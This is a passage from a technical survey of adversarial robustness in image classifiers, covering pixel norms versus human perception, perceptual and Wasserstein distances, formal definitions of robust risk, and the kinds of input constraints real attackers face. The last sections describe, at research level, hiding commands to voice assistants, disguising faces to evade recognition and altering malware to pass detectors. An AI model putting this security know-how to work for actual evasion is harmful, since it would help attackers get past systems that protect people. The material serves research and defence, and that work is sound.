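The argument from comparability supports agreeing on budgets in advance, but not limiting them to one. The 2017 competition ranked 107 defences using four budgets, and Redgrave and Czajka also report results at four. A leaderboard that published results at the same four budgets for every model would make models just as easy to compare, and it would show which ones do well only near 8/255.

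## Why pixel distance and human judgement come apart

Reporting results at several budgets doesn't help if the norm ranks changes differently from the way people do. Images that look alike can be far apart in pixel distance, as with the black-and-white border that moved by one pixel, and a small change in pixel distance can alter what people see, as with the ship that disappeared into the fog.

### Far apart in pixels, alike to people

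Small shifts and rotations are the simplest example of the first problem. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width, which is three pixels for CIFAR-10. When they tried 775 combinations on each image, the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 93% to 3%. With only ten random combinations per image, it fell to 20%.

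Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured how far two adversarial pictures were from their originals. A network classified a picture of a dog as a cat and a picture of a horse as a truck, while people still saw a dog and a horse. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The largest change to a single value (the L∞ distance) was at least 0.87, compared with a usual budget of 0.031, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, compared with a usual budget of 0.5.

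Adversarial training within an L∞ ball gave little protection against the shifts and rotations. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept only 6% accuracy under them. On MNIST, such training lowered accuracy from the ordinary network's 26% to 1.2%.

### Close in pixels, different to people

To test the opposite case, Sharif and his co-authors recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to fool people as well. For the L0 test, a team member edited 75 digits by hand, changing as few pixels as possible. For L2 and L∞, an algorithm searched for altered images with low structural similarity (SSIM, a standard score of how alike two images look) to the original.

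| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last three columns show how often people gave the original label. The digit result is the clearest, because people were nearly as confident about the hand-edited digits as about the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). In the other two tests, confidence fell to about 3, so many pictures had probably become unclear without turning into a different object.

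The CIFAR-10 changes were also large by current standards, at twelve times the RobustBench budget in L2 distance and about three times in L∞ distance. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might make it impossible to fool people. However, Bartoldson and colleagues later found that some CIFAR-10 images no longer match their original labels even when the L∞ change is limited to 8/255.

### Why no single budget avoids both problems

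*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example within the budget ε of a correctly labelled original. In a sensitivity example, the classifier changes its answer although the true label is supposed to stay the same. In an invariance example, the true label changes but the classifier keeps its old answer. Lowering the budget reduces one of these problems and makes the other worse. Benchmarks count invariance examples as successes for the classifier, and only the error-region definition treats them as mistakes.

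Suppose a change of 0.3 can turn a particular handwritten 3 into a 5, while a change of 0.4 can make its background grey and leave it a clear 3. A classifier that is perfectly robust at ε = 0.2 may still misread the grey 3, but one that is perfectly robust at ε = 0.4 must label the 5 as a 3. A classifier that is perfectly robust at ε = 0.35 can make both mistakes.

The picture of a 5 is closer to the original than the grey 3 is. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer than any image with a different label. Lp norms do not meet this condition for photographs. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

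They then looked for invariance examples on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models had achieved strong robustness. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched slightly rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes for a close match, then changed the test digit towards that match as far as the budget allowed. One author also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people helped label the images, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of the labels for an image agreed on the same new digit. At an L∞ budget of 0.4, 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones succeeded.

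One of the tested models was certified to have at least 87% robust accuracy at this budget. It agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples (63% in the paper's detailed results) and on 12% of the handmade ones, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that predictions would match the original labels, and many of the altered images now showed a different digit.

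More robust models did worse on these examples. Among the automatically generated examples at a budget of 0.3 whose human label had changed, an undefended network gave the new label on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that budget gave it on none. The sample was small, but the pattern was the same for other robust models and for the L0 attack.

A model this insensitive can still score well on the test set because MNIST contains only centred and straightened digits, few of which resemble the altered ones. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the models closer to human judgement. Even then, models trained with large budgets agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

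### Why a perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

One might hope to replace the norm with a distance that is aligned with human labels. Tramèr and his co-authors proved that constructing one is as hard as constructing a classifier that never errs. Suppose somebody has such a distance for handwritten digits:

1. Store one correctly labelled example of each digit, ten pictures in all.
2. Take any new picture, for example a 7, and measure its distance to each of the ten.
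3. Because the distance is aligned, the stored 7 is closer to the new picture than any stored picture with a different label.
4. Return the label of the nearest stored picture, which is therefore always correct.

This is a nearest-neighbour classifier, and it needs no training beyond the ten pictures, so a researcher who could build the ideal threat model would not need it to train a robust classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we define the distance between two pictures as 0 when the classifier gives them the same label and 1 when it does not.

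The lemma leaves room for distances that improve on pixel norms, because alignment is a very strict requirement. Every 7 has to be closer to every other 7 than to any other digit, however differently people write them. A distance that only identified changes too small for people to notice would not have to meet this requirement.

### Other norms and the cost of moving light

The smallest fix is to choose a different norm. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, note that researchers usually pick p = 1, 2 or ∞ without studying the choice systematically. They tested values from 1 to 2 and found that 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and keeping the changes smooth. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on just-noticeable changes, in which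 p = 3 came closest to matching human perception but left a lot of variation unexplained. The recommendations differ partly because Duhme et al. measured properties of the changes, not people's reactions to them.

No choice of p in an Lp norm determines what a change looks like. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Attacks limited in this norm tend to make large changes to a few values. When they also capped the change to each value at 32/255 or less, the attacks on standard models kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change shrank by 80%. The same L1 limit therefore allows both a few conspicuous spots and a faint pattern across many pixels.

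The Wasserstein distance accounts for where the changes occur. It treats an image as a quantity of light spread over the pixels and measures the cheapest way to rearrange one image into another, where the cost is the share of light moved times the distance it travels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a threat model and illustrated it with a six-pixel image. A similar example uses a row of six pixels with the values (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0):

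| Changed image | What happened | L∞ | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | everything moved one pixel to the right | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 40% of the light moved three pixels | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The shift is the larger change under L∞ but the smaller one under the Wasserstein distance. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that the Wasserstein distance, unlike the L2 distance, also grows roughly in proportion to the strength of common real-world changes.

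At a Wasserstein budget of 0.1, Wong and his co-authors' attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack to 76%, but that figure is probably too high. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) showed that the attack was substantially weaker than it could have been, because Wong's approximate method used much less than the permitted distance.

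The budget was also too small to include the changes that motivated it. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the light by one pixel, but moving an object on a black background by one pixel moves all of the light and requires a budget of 1. The attacker cannot brighten a picture at any budget, because the total amount of light has to stay the same. Small rearrangements can still change the label, for example by closing the lower loop of a 5 to make a 6. In the same behavioural experiment, this distance did not match human judgements either.

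### Distances computed by neural networks

A third approach uses a neural network to measure similarity. The best-known version, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), runs both images through a trained image classifier, records and rescales the activations in its internal layers, and takes the Euclidean distance between the two sets of activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used LPIPS to limit how much an attacker can change an image.

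An online study tested whether LPIPS distance matches human judgement. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and judged whether the two were the same. The altered images came from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Across these combinations, the average LPIPS distance correlated strongly with how often people noticed the change (r = 0.94). However, averages hide differences between individual images, and *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* found that distances based on a network's internal activity did not match people's judgements.

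Laidlaw and his co-authors then trained networks against attacks within an LPIPS budget. Here are some of their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | L∞, 8/255 | All four other attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| All four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS attacks | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The fourth column gives the share of images on which the network withstood L∞, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks. The network trained on LPIPS attacks did best here, although it was trained on none of these four. This is the best evidence that a perceptual distance captures something pixel norms miss. But compared with the L∞-trained network, its accuracy was 15 points lower on ordinary images and 20 points lower under attack at the usual L∞ budget, and the strongest attack within the LPIPS budget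 still made it misclassify most images.

A learned distance is the output of a network, so attackers can fool it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that imperceptible changes often reverse the results of these distances without changing people's judgements. A defender who relies on LPIPS may therefore exclude a change that no person would notice. Shirian and colleagues report that their capped attacks on ImageNet had lower LPIPS distances at selected caps, but they do not conclude that people would fail to see the changes.

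LPIPS budgets also exclude visible changes that look natural. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers compared real photographs with versions whose colours or textures had been adversarially altered. They picked the altered version as the realistic one 47.6% of the time for colour and 43.3% for texture, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

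### Several attacks at once, and attacks nobody trained on

Sharif and colleagues explain why combining distances may not fix what each one misses. If an altered image must be close to the original under both of two distances, the rule still excludes every harmless change that either distance excludes. If closeness under one is enough, the rule still admits every label-changing image that either distance admits.

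Training on several attacks also has practical drawbacks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, training on all four attacks cut accuracy at the usual L∞ budget from 49.0% to 25.7% and gave almost no protection against the LPIPS attack. Engstrom and colleagues improved resistance to shifts and rotations by training on the worst of ten random transformations and taking a vote over the network's predictions for several transformed copies of each input. This raised worst-case accuracy from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. But when an attacker combined shifts and rotations with small pixel changes, the reductions in accuracy were roughly additive.

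In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested models on attacks not used in training, instead of looking for the right distance. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, includes four newly designed attacks, against which the defences of the time gave little robustness. Such a test can expose a defence that has adapted to only one norm. However, an attack stops being unforeseen once it is in a public benchmark, because developers can train on it. Each attack also needs its own budget, so the problem of choosing one has to be solved for every attack. Laidlaw and his co-authors partly solve this by setting the budgets so that people notice the different attacks about equally often.

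### People can be fooled too

Human judgement depends on how long people look, although all these comparisons treat it as fixed. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The participants chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The images had L∞ changes of 32/255, designed to fool ten networks at once after a filter imitated the blur of the human eye.

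People made more mistakes on these images than on unaltered ones. Noise alone could have caused this, so the experiment included control images to which the same changes were added upside down. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the originals, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the controls. In a further test, neither of the labels offered was right. For instance, people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's label significantly more than half the time.

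With unlimited time, people generally still gave the original label, and Elsayed and colleagues conclude that they had fooled their participants without changing what the pictures showed. This conclusion holds only if the true label does not depend on the participants' answers. If whatever people say were correct by definition, nobody could ever fool a person. The definition of a labelling oracle therefore has to specify the viewing conditions as well as the people. For an attack designed to mislead people who look for as long as they like, the true label would have to come from something other than their answers.

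### How much more a network accepts

Recent work suggests that the choice of distance does not fully explain the gap between people and networks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by repeatedly starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network confidently classified it as, say, a cat. They estimated that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

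Many of the images that the network confidently classifies as cats look like noise to people. If this "cat" set fills almost the whole space of possible images, a picture of a dog is always close to some image in it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the set of photographs, and their images began to resemble the right object only in the few classes with the lowest dimensions.

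The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the images people would call a cat include drawings and very noisy images as well as photographs. Dimension alone also doesn't explain why such small changes are enough. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified geometric model, a random image is at an L2 distance of about 7 even from a set that fills all 3,072 dimensions, whereas changes of 1 fooled Laidlaw and his co-authors' undefended network on practically every CIFAR-10 image.

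## Worst case, average case and the definitions between them

Robust accuracy combines a worst case over changes with an average over inputs. The attacker picks the change, and chance picks the image.

The score therefore guarantees nothing about any particular input. The leading CIFAR-10 network withstands known attacks on about 74% of test images, but this figure doesn't show whether it would withstand them on a given new image. A certificate for that image would prove that the network's answer stays the same within the budget, but not that the answer is correct. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that certified accuracy is itself the probability that a random input qualifies for a certificate. A deterministic certificate for a particular input, however, holds with certainty.

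### Two classifiers and five definitions

Suppose classifier A labels every image correctly but fails on a millionth of the norm ball around each one. Classifier B fails on the whole ball around 30% of images and nowhere in the ball around the other 70%. Which is more robust depends on the definition of robustness. The five definitions below run roughly from weakest to strongest. In each, P is the distribution of images x with true labels y, C is the classifier and δ is the change to x.

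The weakest is the error rate under random noise. Here δ comes from a noise distribution r, for example the uniform distribution over the ball:

$$R_{\text{noise}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big(C(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\Big]$$

This average hides how the failures are spread over the inputs. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimated the probability of failure separately for each input. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, added a tolerance ρ, so that an input counts as a failure only if the classifier mislabels more than that share of its ball:

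$$R_{\rho}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big(C(x+\delta)\neq y\big)>\rho\Big]$$

If 2% of inputs exceed a tolerance of 1%, the error under noise is at most 3%. The reverse does not hold, because every input could slightly exceed the tolerance when the error under noise is just over 1%.

Robust risk is one minus robust accuracy:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,C(x+\delta)\neq y\ \text{ for some }\ \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\,\big]$$

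Distributional robustness lets the attacker replace the whole distribution of images with a nearby one, Q:

$$R_{W}=\sup_{Q:\;W_s(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[C(x)\neq y\big]$$

W is the Wasserstein distance again, but it now measures how far whole images, with their labels, must move to turn P into Q. With s = ∞, it is the largest distance any image moves. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proved that this version equals robust risk for two classes. With s = 1, it is the average distance, so the attacker can leave some images alone and move others further than ε. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that such versions are at least as strict as robust risk. Suppose every image is 0.8 away from its nearest error and ε is 0.5. Robust risk is then zero, but an attacker who only has to keep the average at 0.5 can move 62.5%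 of the images the full 0.8 to an error.

The last definition has no average over inputs:

$$C(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }(x,y)\text{ and every }\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

It is stricter than any limit on robust risk. But it does not imply distributional robustness with s = 1, because the classifier in the example meets it and still fails on 62.5% of the shifted images.

| Measure | A | B |
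|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under random noise | 99.9999% | 70% |
| Inputs within a tolerance of 1% | 100% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy | 0% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the worst nearby distribution | 0% | at most 70% |
| Guarantee for every input | no | no |

### Which attacker makes each ranking right

A is the better choice when the changes are accidental, such as camera noise, or when an attacker can only try random changes. After 1,000 tries on one image, such an attacker has a 0.1% chance of having fooled A and a 30% chance of having fooled B. The chance for B stays at 30% however many tries the attacker makes, and the chance for A passes 30% only after about 357,000 tries on the same image.

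B is the better choice against an attacker who receives a random image and can search for a damaging change. The failing millionth of A's ball may be easy to find. Suppose the images come from CIFAR-10, the budget is 8/255, and the failing millionth lies beyond a flat boundary on which all pixel values have equal influence. Random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out, so they almost never reach the boundary. An attacker who pushes every value in the right direction reaches it by changing each by about 0.4/255, and can find that direction with a single gradient.

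An attacker who can choose the image defeats both classifiers, since against B it is enough to submit one of the 30% unaltered.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 trained models and found real pairs that resemble A and B. These results are for one type of network on CIFAR-10, with random noise of up to 0.03 per value:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under noise, images first labelled correctly | Under noise, all images | Under AutoAttack |
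|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| With PGD attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 46.34% |

*PRBench* reports the third column and concludes that adversarial training usually improves resistance to noise more than methods designed for that purpose do. This conclusion depends on leaving out the images that a network mislabels even without noise. The fourth column, the product of the second and third, counts those images as failures, and the network trained with noise then leads by almost ten points. The fourth column is the relevant one for someone with a noisy camera, who is affected by those errors too. With noise four times as large, the adversarially trained network leads by both measures (79.5% against 66.4% on all images).

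Robey and colleagues calculate success rates over all images. At a tolerance of 1%, their training method succeeded on 88.55% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.32% for adversarial training with PGD. Under a PGD attack, the network trained with their method was 0.71% accurate and the adversarially trained network was 47.07% accurate.

### When rare errors force nearby errors

A network can make almost no errors on random inputs and still have an error close to nearly every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on an artificial problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A point's distance from the centre gives its true label, so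 a computer can serve as the labelling oracle.

A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million others. It was then attacked with PGD, and the point was moved back onto its own sphere after each step so that its true label could not change. On average, the attack found an error at a distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. That is very close, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

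They also proved a bound for every classifier. If it errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With 500 dimensions, this comes to 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Making errors 10,000 times rarer therefore only doubles the distance. The proof resembles the one for bit strings, with a cap around one pole of the sphere in place of the strings with the fewest ones.

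The result holds only if the classifier makes some errors, and errors are avoidable on this problem. A simpler network suited to the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly after training on 50 million points, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that is nearly perfect, even under attack, with a modest amount of data.

The inputs must also be spread evenly over a sphere, but images are not. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with 0.7% test error, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore does not prevent a classifier from being much more robust at the same test error.

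*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives another reason to doubt that test error explains most adversarial examples. On a controlled visual task, test errors tended to lie near the true boundary between classes, while adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to inputs that the task itself could produce reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%. On the spheres, by contrast, the attack succeeded under the same restriction.

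### Noise as a predictor of attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for a similar relation on photographs, using errors under noise instead of ordinary test errors. They added normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. For a linear classifier that errs on a share μ of the noisy versions of an image, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of exactly

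$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away from the original, about 24 times d.

For most test images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD found the nearest error at roughly the distance the formula predicts, even though neural networks are not linear. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect given how often these networks misclassify noisy images.

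They also cite a theorem that holds for any classifier, linear or not: at least half of the noisy versions of an image lie within d of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean original, which could be much further from any error. This happened with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which had become more robust to small changes but not to noise. The analysis also assumes that noise never changes the true label, and it covers only noise. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, for example, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

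The relation provides a check that needs little computation. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made gradients useless to attackers, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. If a new defence greatly raises measured robust accuracy but not accuracy in noise, its evaluators should suspect that their attacks are failing because the gradients are useless rather than because the model is robust.

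### To sample or to search

Wang and colleagues argue for average-case measures using the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on different hospitals' equipment. One network might withstand every small change on 80% of scans but often fail under random noise on the rest. Another might withstand 95% of random changes overall but have adversarial examples near many more scans. If nobody tampers with the scans, patients are better off with the second network. Webb and colleagues argue similarly that a perfectly robust network for self-driving cars is almost certainly out of reach, so a manufacturer needs to know whether the probability of failure is acceptably low.

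Average-case robustness is also easier to learn. Wang and colleagues cite adversarial training on CIFAR-10 that reached 97% robust accuracy on the training images but only 47% on the test images. Robey and colleagues studied a problem with two normally distributed classes and proved that the loss in accuracy shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows for any positive tolerance, but not for a tolerance of zero.

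This result arises because nearly every random change in high dimensions moves an image almost parallel to the boundary between the classes. With 3,072 values and an L2 budget of 0.5, 99% of the changes within the budget move the image less than 0.021 towards the boundary, while an attacker can move it by the full 0.5. A tolerance of 1% therefore ignores exactly the changes that an attacker would look for, which is the best argument against using such a tolerance for security. The tolerance may still be acceptable if the attacker has few tries and cannot tell a good direction from a bad one, but an attacker with a substitute model can often tell them apart without any queries.

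Even measuring rare failures requires a search. Random sampling would need about 3 million points around a single image to have a 95% chance of finding one of A's failures. Webb and colleagues instead use adaptive multi-level splitting, which starts with random points in the ball and keeps those closest to being mislabelled, such as the closest 10%. It copies these points and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy back past the cutoff for that 10%. It then selects the closest 10% again and repeats the process until it reaches mislabelled points. If this takes six rounds, the estimated failure probability is one tenth multiplied by itself six times, or one in a million. The method also returns the mislabelled points, so anyone who can read the model's output scores could use it as an attack.

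### Guarantees for the average and for the worst distribution

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtained a guarantee by charging the attacker for distance, as Lowd and Meek had charged their spammer for changing words. If ℓ is the loss, c(x, x′) the cost of turning x into x′, and t the limit on the average cost, then for every price γ

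$$\sup_{Q:\;W_c(P,Q)\le t}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma t+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(x',y)-\gamma\,c(x,x')\big\}\Big]$$

Finding the maximum is normally intractable. But if the network is smooth and the penalty is high enough, the expression in braces has a single peak, which gradient steps find reliably. A high penalty corresponds to a weak attacker, so the method guarantees only small to moderate robustness. The bound applies only to the average loss, so any individual image may still fail.

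More recent guarantees need less computation or fewer assumptions. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds adversarial risk from above and below using only the training data, with almost no assumptions about its distribution. The user can specify any set of adversarial changes, including ones much larger than those used in training. The bounds apply to support vector regression, which predicts an interval for a number, and to related methods, but not to deep networks in general.

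Campi and colleagues also connect robust risk to distributional robustness. If the data shift by an average distance of μ, the risk on the shifted data is at most the robust risk for changes up to R, plus μ/R. This is because at most a fraction μ/R of the inputs can move further than R, and the robust risk covers the rest. The earlier example reaches this bound, since 0.5/0.8 is 62.5%. A low robust risk therefore gives some protection against an attacker with an average budget if R is large compared with μ, but almost none if R is close to μ.

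Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, proved a lower bound on the probability that a classifier withstands random changes. They state it in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

$$\Pr(\text{correct under noise})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\text{average loss under noise}}{\text{smallest loss at any error}}$$

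With the usual loss function, a misclassified input has a loss of at least 0.69, because the network gives the true label a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.069 under noise therefore guarantees at least 90% accuracy under that noise. Their training method generates adversarial examples but gives the most damaging ones less weight, which suits random changes better than deliberate ones. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) also deals with random changes and proposes a simple black-box measure that suggests an upper bound on a network's mean squared error, with high probability. Classifier A could do very well on both measures and still have a robust accuracy of 0%.

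## Five kinds of constraint on the attacker's input, tested on real systems

Most of the definitions so far require the attacker's input to stay close to a given image. Real attackers face other limits, which depend on what they want and on who might see the input. Gilmer and colleagues sorted these limits into five action spaces (sets of inputs an attacker may submit) and matched them with systems that people have a reason to attack.

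| Action space | Starting point | Who chooses it | What a human observer must think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | yes | chance (a draw from the data) | that nothing has changed, even next to the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | yes | chance (a draw from the data) | that the content is the same, for example the same person, however obvious the changes |
| Non-suspicious input | none needed | the attacker, if there is one | that the input is real |
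| Content-constrained input | none needed | the attacker, if there is one | that it shows the required kind of content, for example any cat (for software, nothing, but the payload must work) |
| Unconstrained input | none needed | the attacker, if there is one | nothing |

Some of these spaces contain others. A change that nobody can detect also preserves the content, and a content-preserving change also meets a content constraint, since an altered picture of one particular cat is still a picture of a cat. A filter that catches every content-constrained input therefore also catches the content-preserving and indistinguishable ones, much as security in a stronger cryptographic game implies security in a weaker one. Non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs overlap, but neither space contains the other. A garish advertisement can look suspicious and still carry a spammer's message, while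 a good disguise looks normal but carries no message.

Physical limits also restrict the attacker's input, whichever action space applies. Someone who has to fool a camera with make-up can produce fewer inputs than someone who uploads a file.

### Who is watching, and what has to survive

Suppose pirates restream a pay-per-view boxing match, and the platform uses a model to compare streams with the original broadcast. The pirates need a content-preserving change because their audience wants to see this particular match. The viewers want the pirates to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, and pirates already use such tricks.

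Someone who wants to post compromising images of a particular person also has to preserve content, since the victim must stay recognisable. The people who see the picture are neither allies nor opponents of the attacker. The website may ban an account after its first detected upload, which leaves the attacker few attempts, and users can report what the filter misses. An attacker who only wants to get something objectionable onto the site, whoever it shows, has a content-constrained task and can keep trying different pictures. A harasser with twenty photographs of the victim falls between these cases, because he can choose the one that the filter is worst at detecting, which the definition of a content-preserving perturbation doesn't allow.

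An attacker can hide a command to a voice assistant, such as an order to unlock a security system, in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The sound has to be non-suspicious only if somebody is listening and the device carries out the command silently. If the device confirms the command aloud, an attacker who doesn't mind the confirmation has no reason to avoid a strange-sounding command, so the input is unconstrained. It is also unconstrained if the house is empty. Researchers have made some commands that people hear as unintelligible noise and others that are 99% similar to a harmless recording. A listener who has never heard the original recording cannot compare the two, so similarity matters only if it makes the sound less suspicious.

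For face recognition, Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people who are banned from an area and want to get any one member inside. Cameras look for their faces, and guards who don't know the faces check that everyone's face is visible. The group can disguise any member in any way that still looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face, so the input must be non-suspicious. Without the guards, the input would be unconstrained. The task also changes if the system admits only people on a list and a guard compares each visitor with the matching photograph. The attacker must then fool the guard too, and would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses that fool only the computer.

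Spam and malware are content-constrained. Spammers compose images from scratch to get an advertisement past a filter, but if a spammer needs one particular message to arrive, the task is closer to a content-preserving one. Malware must still do damage after the attacker modifies it, but it doesn't need to convince anyone.

A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera, so the input is unconstrained apart from physical limits. Phones that measure depth as well as brightness tighten those limits, although attackers have fooled at least one such phone. If the thief has to unlock the phone in a crowded shop, the input must also be non-suspicious.

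In each case, the kind of constraint depends on the whole situation. For example, adding a guard or a spoken confirmation changes what the attacker may do, even though the classifier stays the same.

### Malware: a feature vector is not a program

A malware detector usually takes a summary of a program as its input. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, uses a list of ones and zeros that records which components, such as permissions and web addresses, an app contains. A linear model then adds up the weights of the components present. An attacker can easily calculate which entries to change to make the app look harmless, but there may be no working app that matches the changed list.

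Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs. They require an attack in the problem space to specify four things:

- the available transformations, for example adding code but not removing it
- the semantics to preserve, such as the program's malicious behaviour
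- plausibility, meaning that a person who inspects the program would take it for a genuine one
- robustness to preprocessing, such as a tool that deletes code that never runs.

Meeting these conditions changes features that the attacker did not intend to change. If x is the original feature list, δ the intended change and T(z) the altered program, the detector sees

$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

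where φ turns a program into its list and η contains the side effects. Suppose a detector flags every app with a score above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.0. Adding a component with a weight of −1.2 should lower the score to −0.2. But the code that uses this component may need others, with a combined weight of 0.5, so the real app scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it.

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack exists only if there is a feature-space attack within the limits that real programs impose. If every change within those limits also corresponds to a valid program, such a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space one. Apps generally don't meet this extra condition, but images meet the equivalent condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, so image researchers can search for attacks directly among pixel values.

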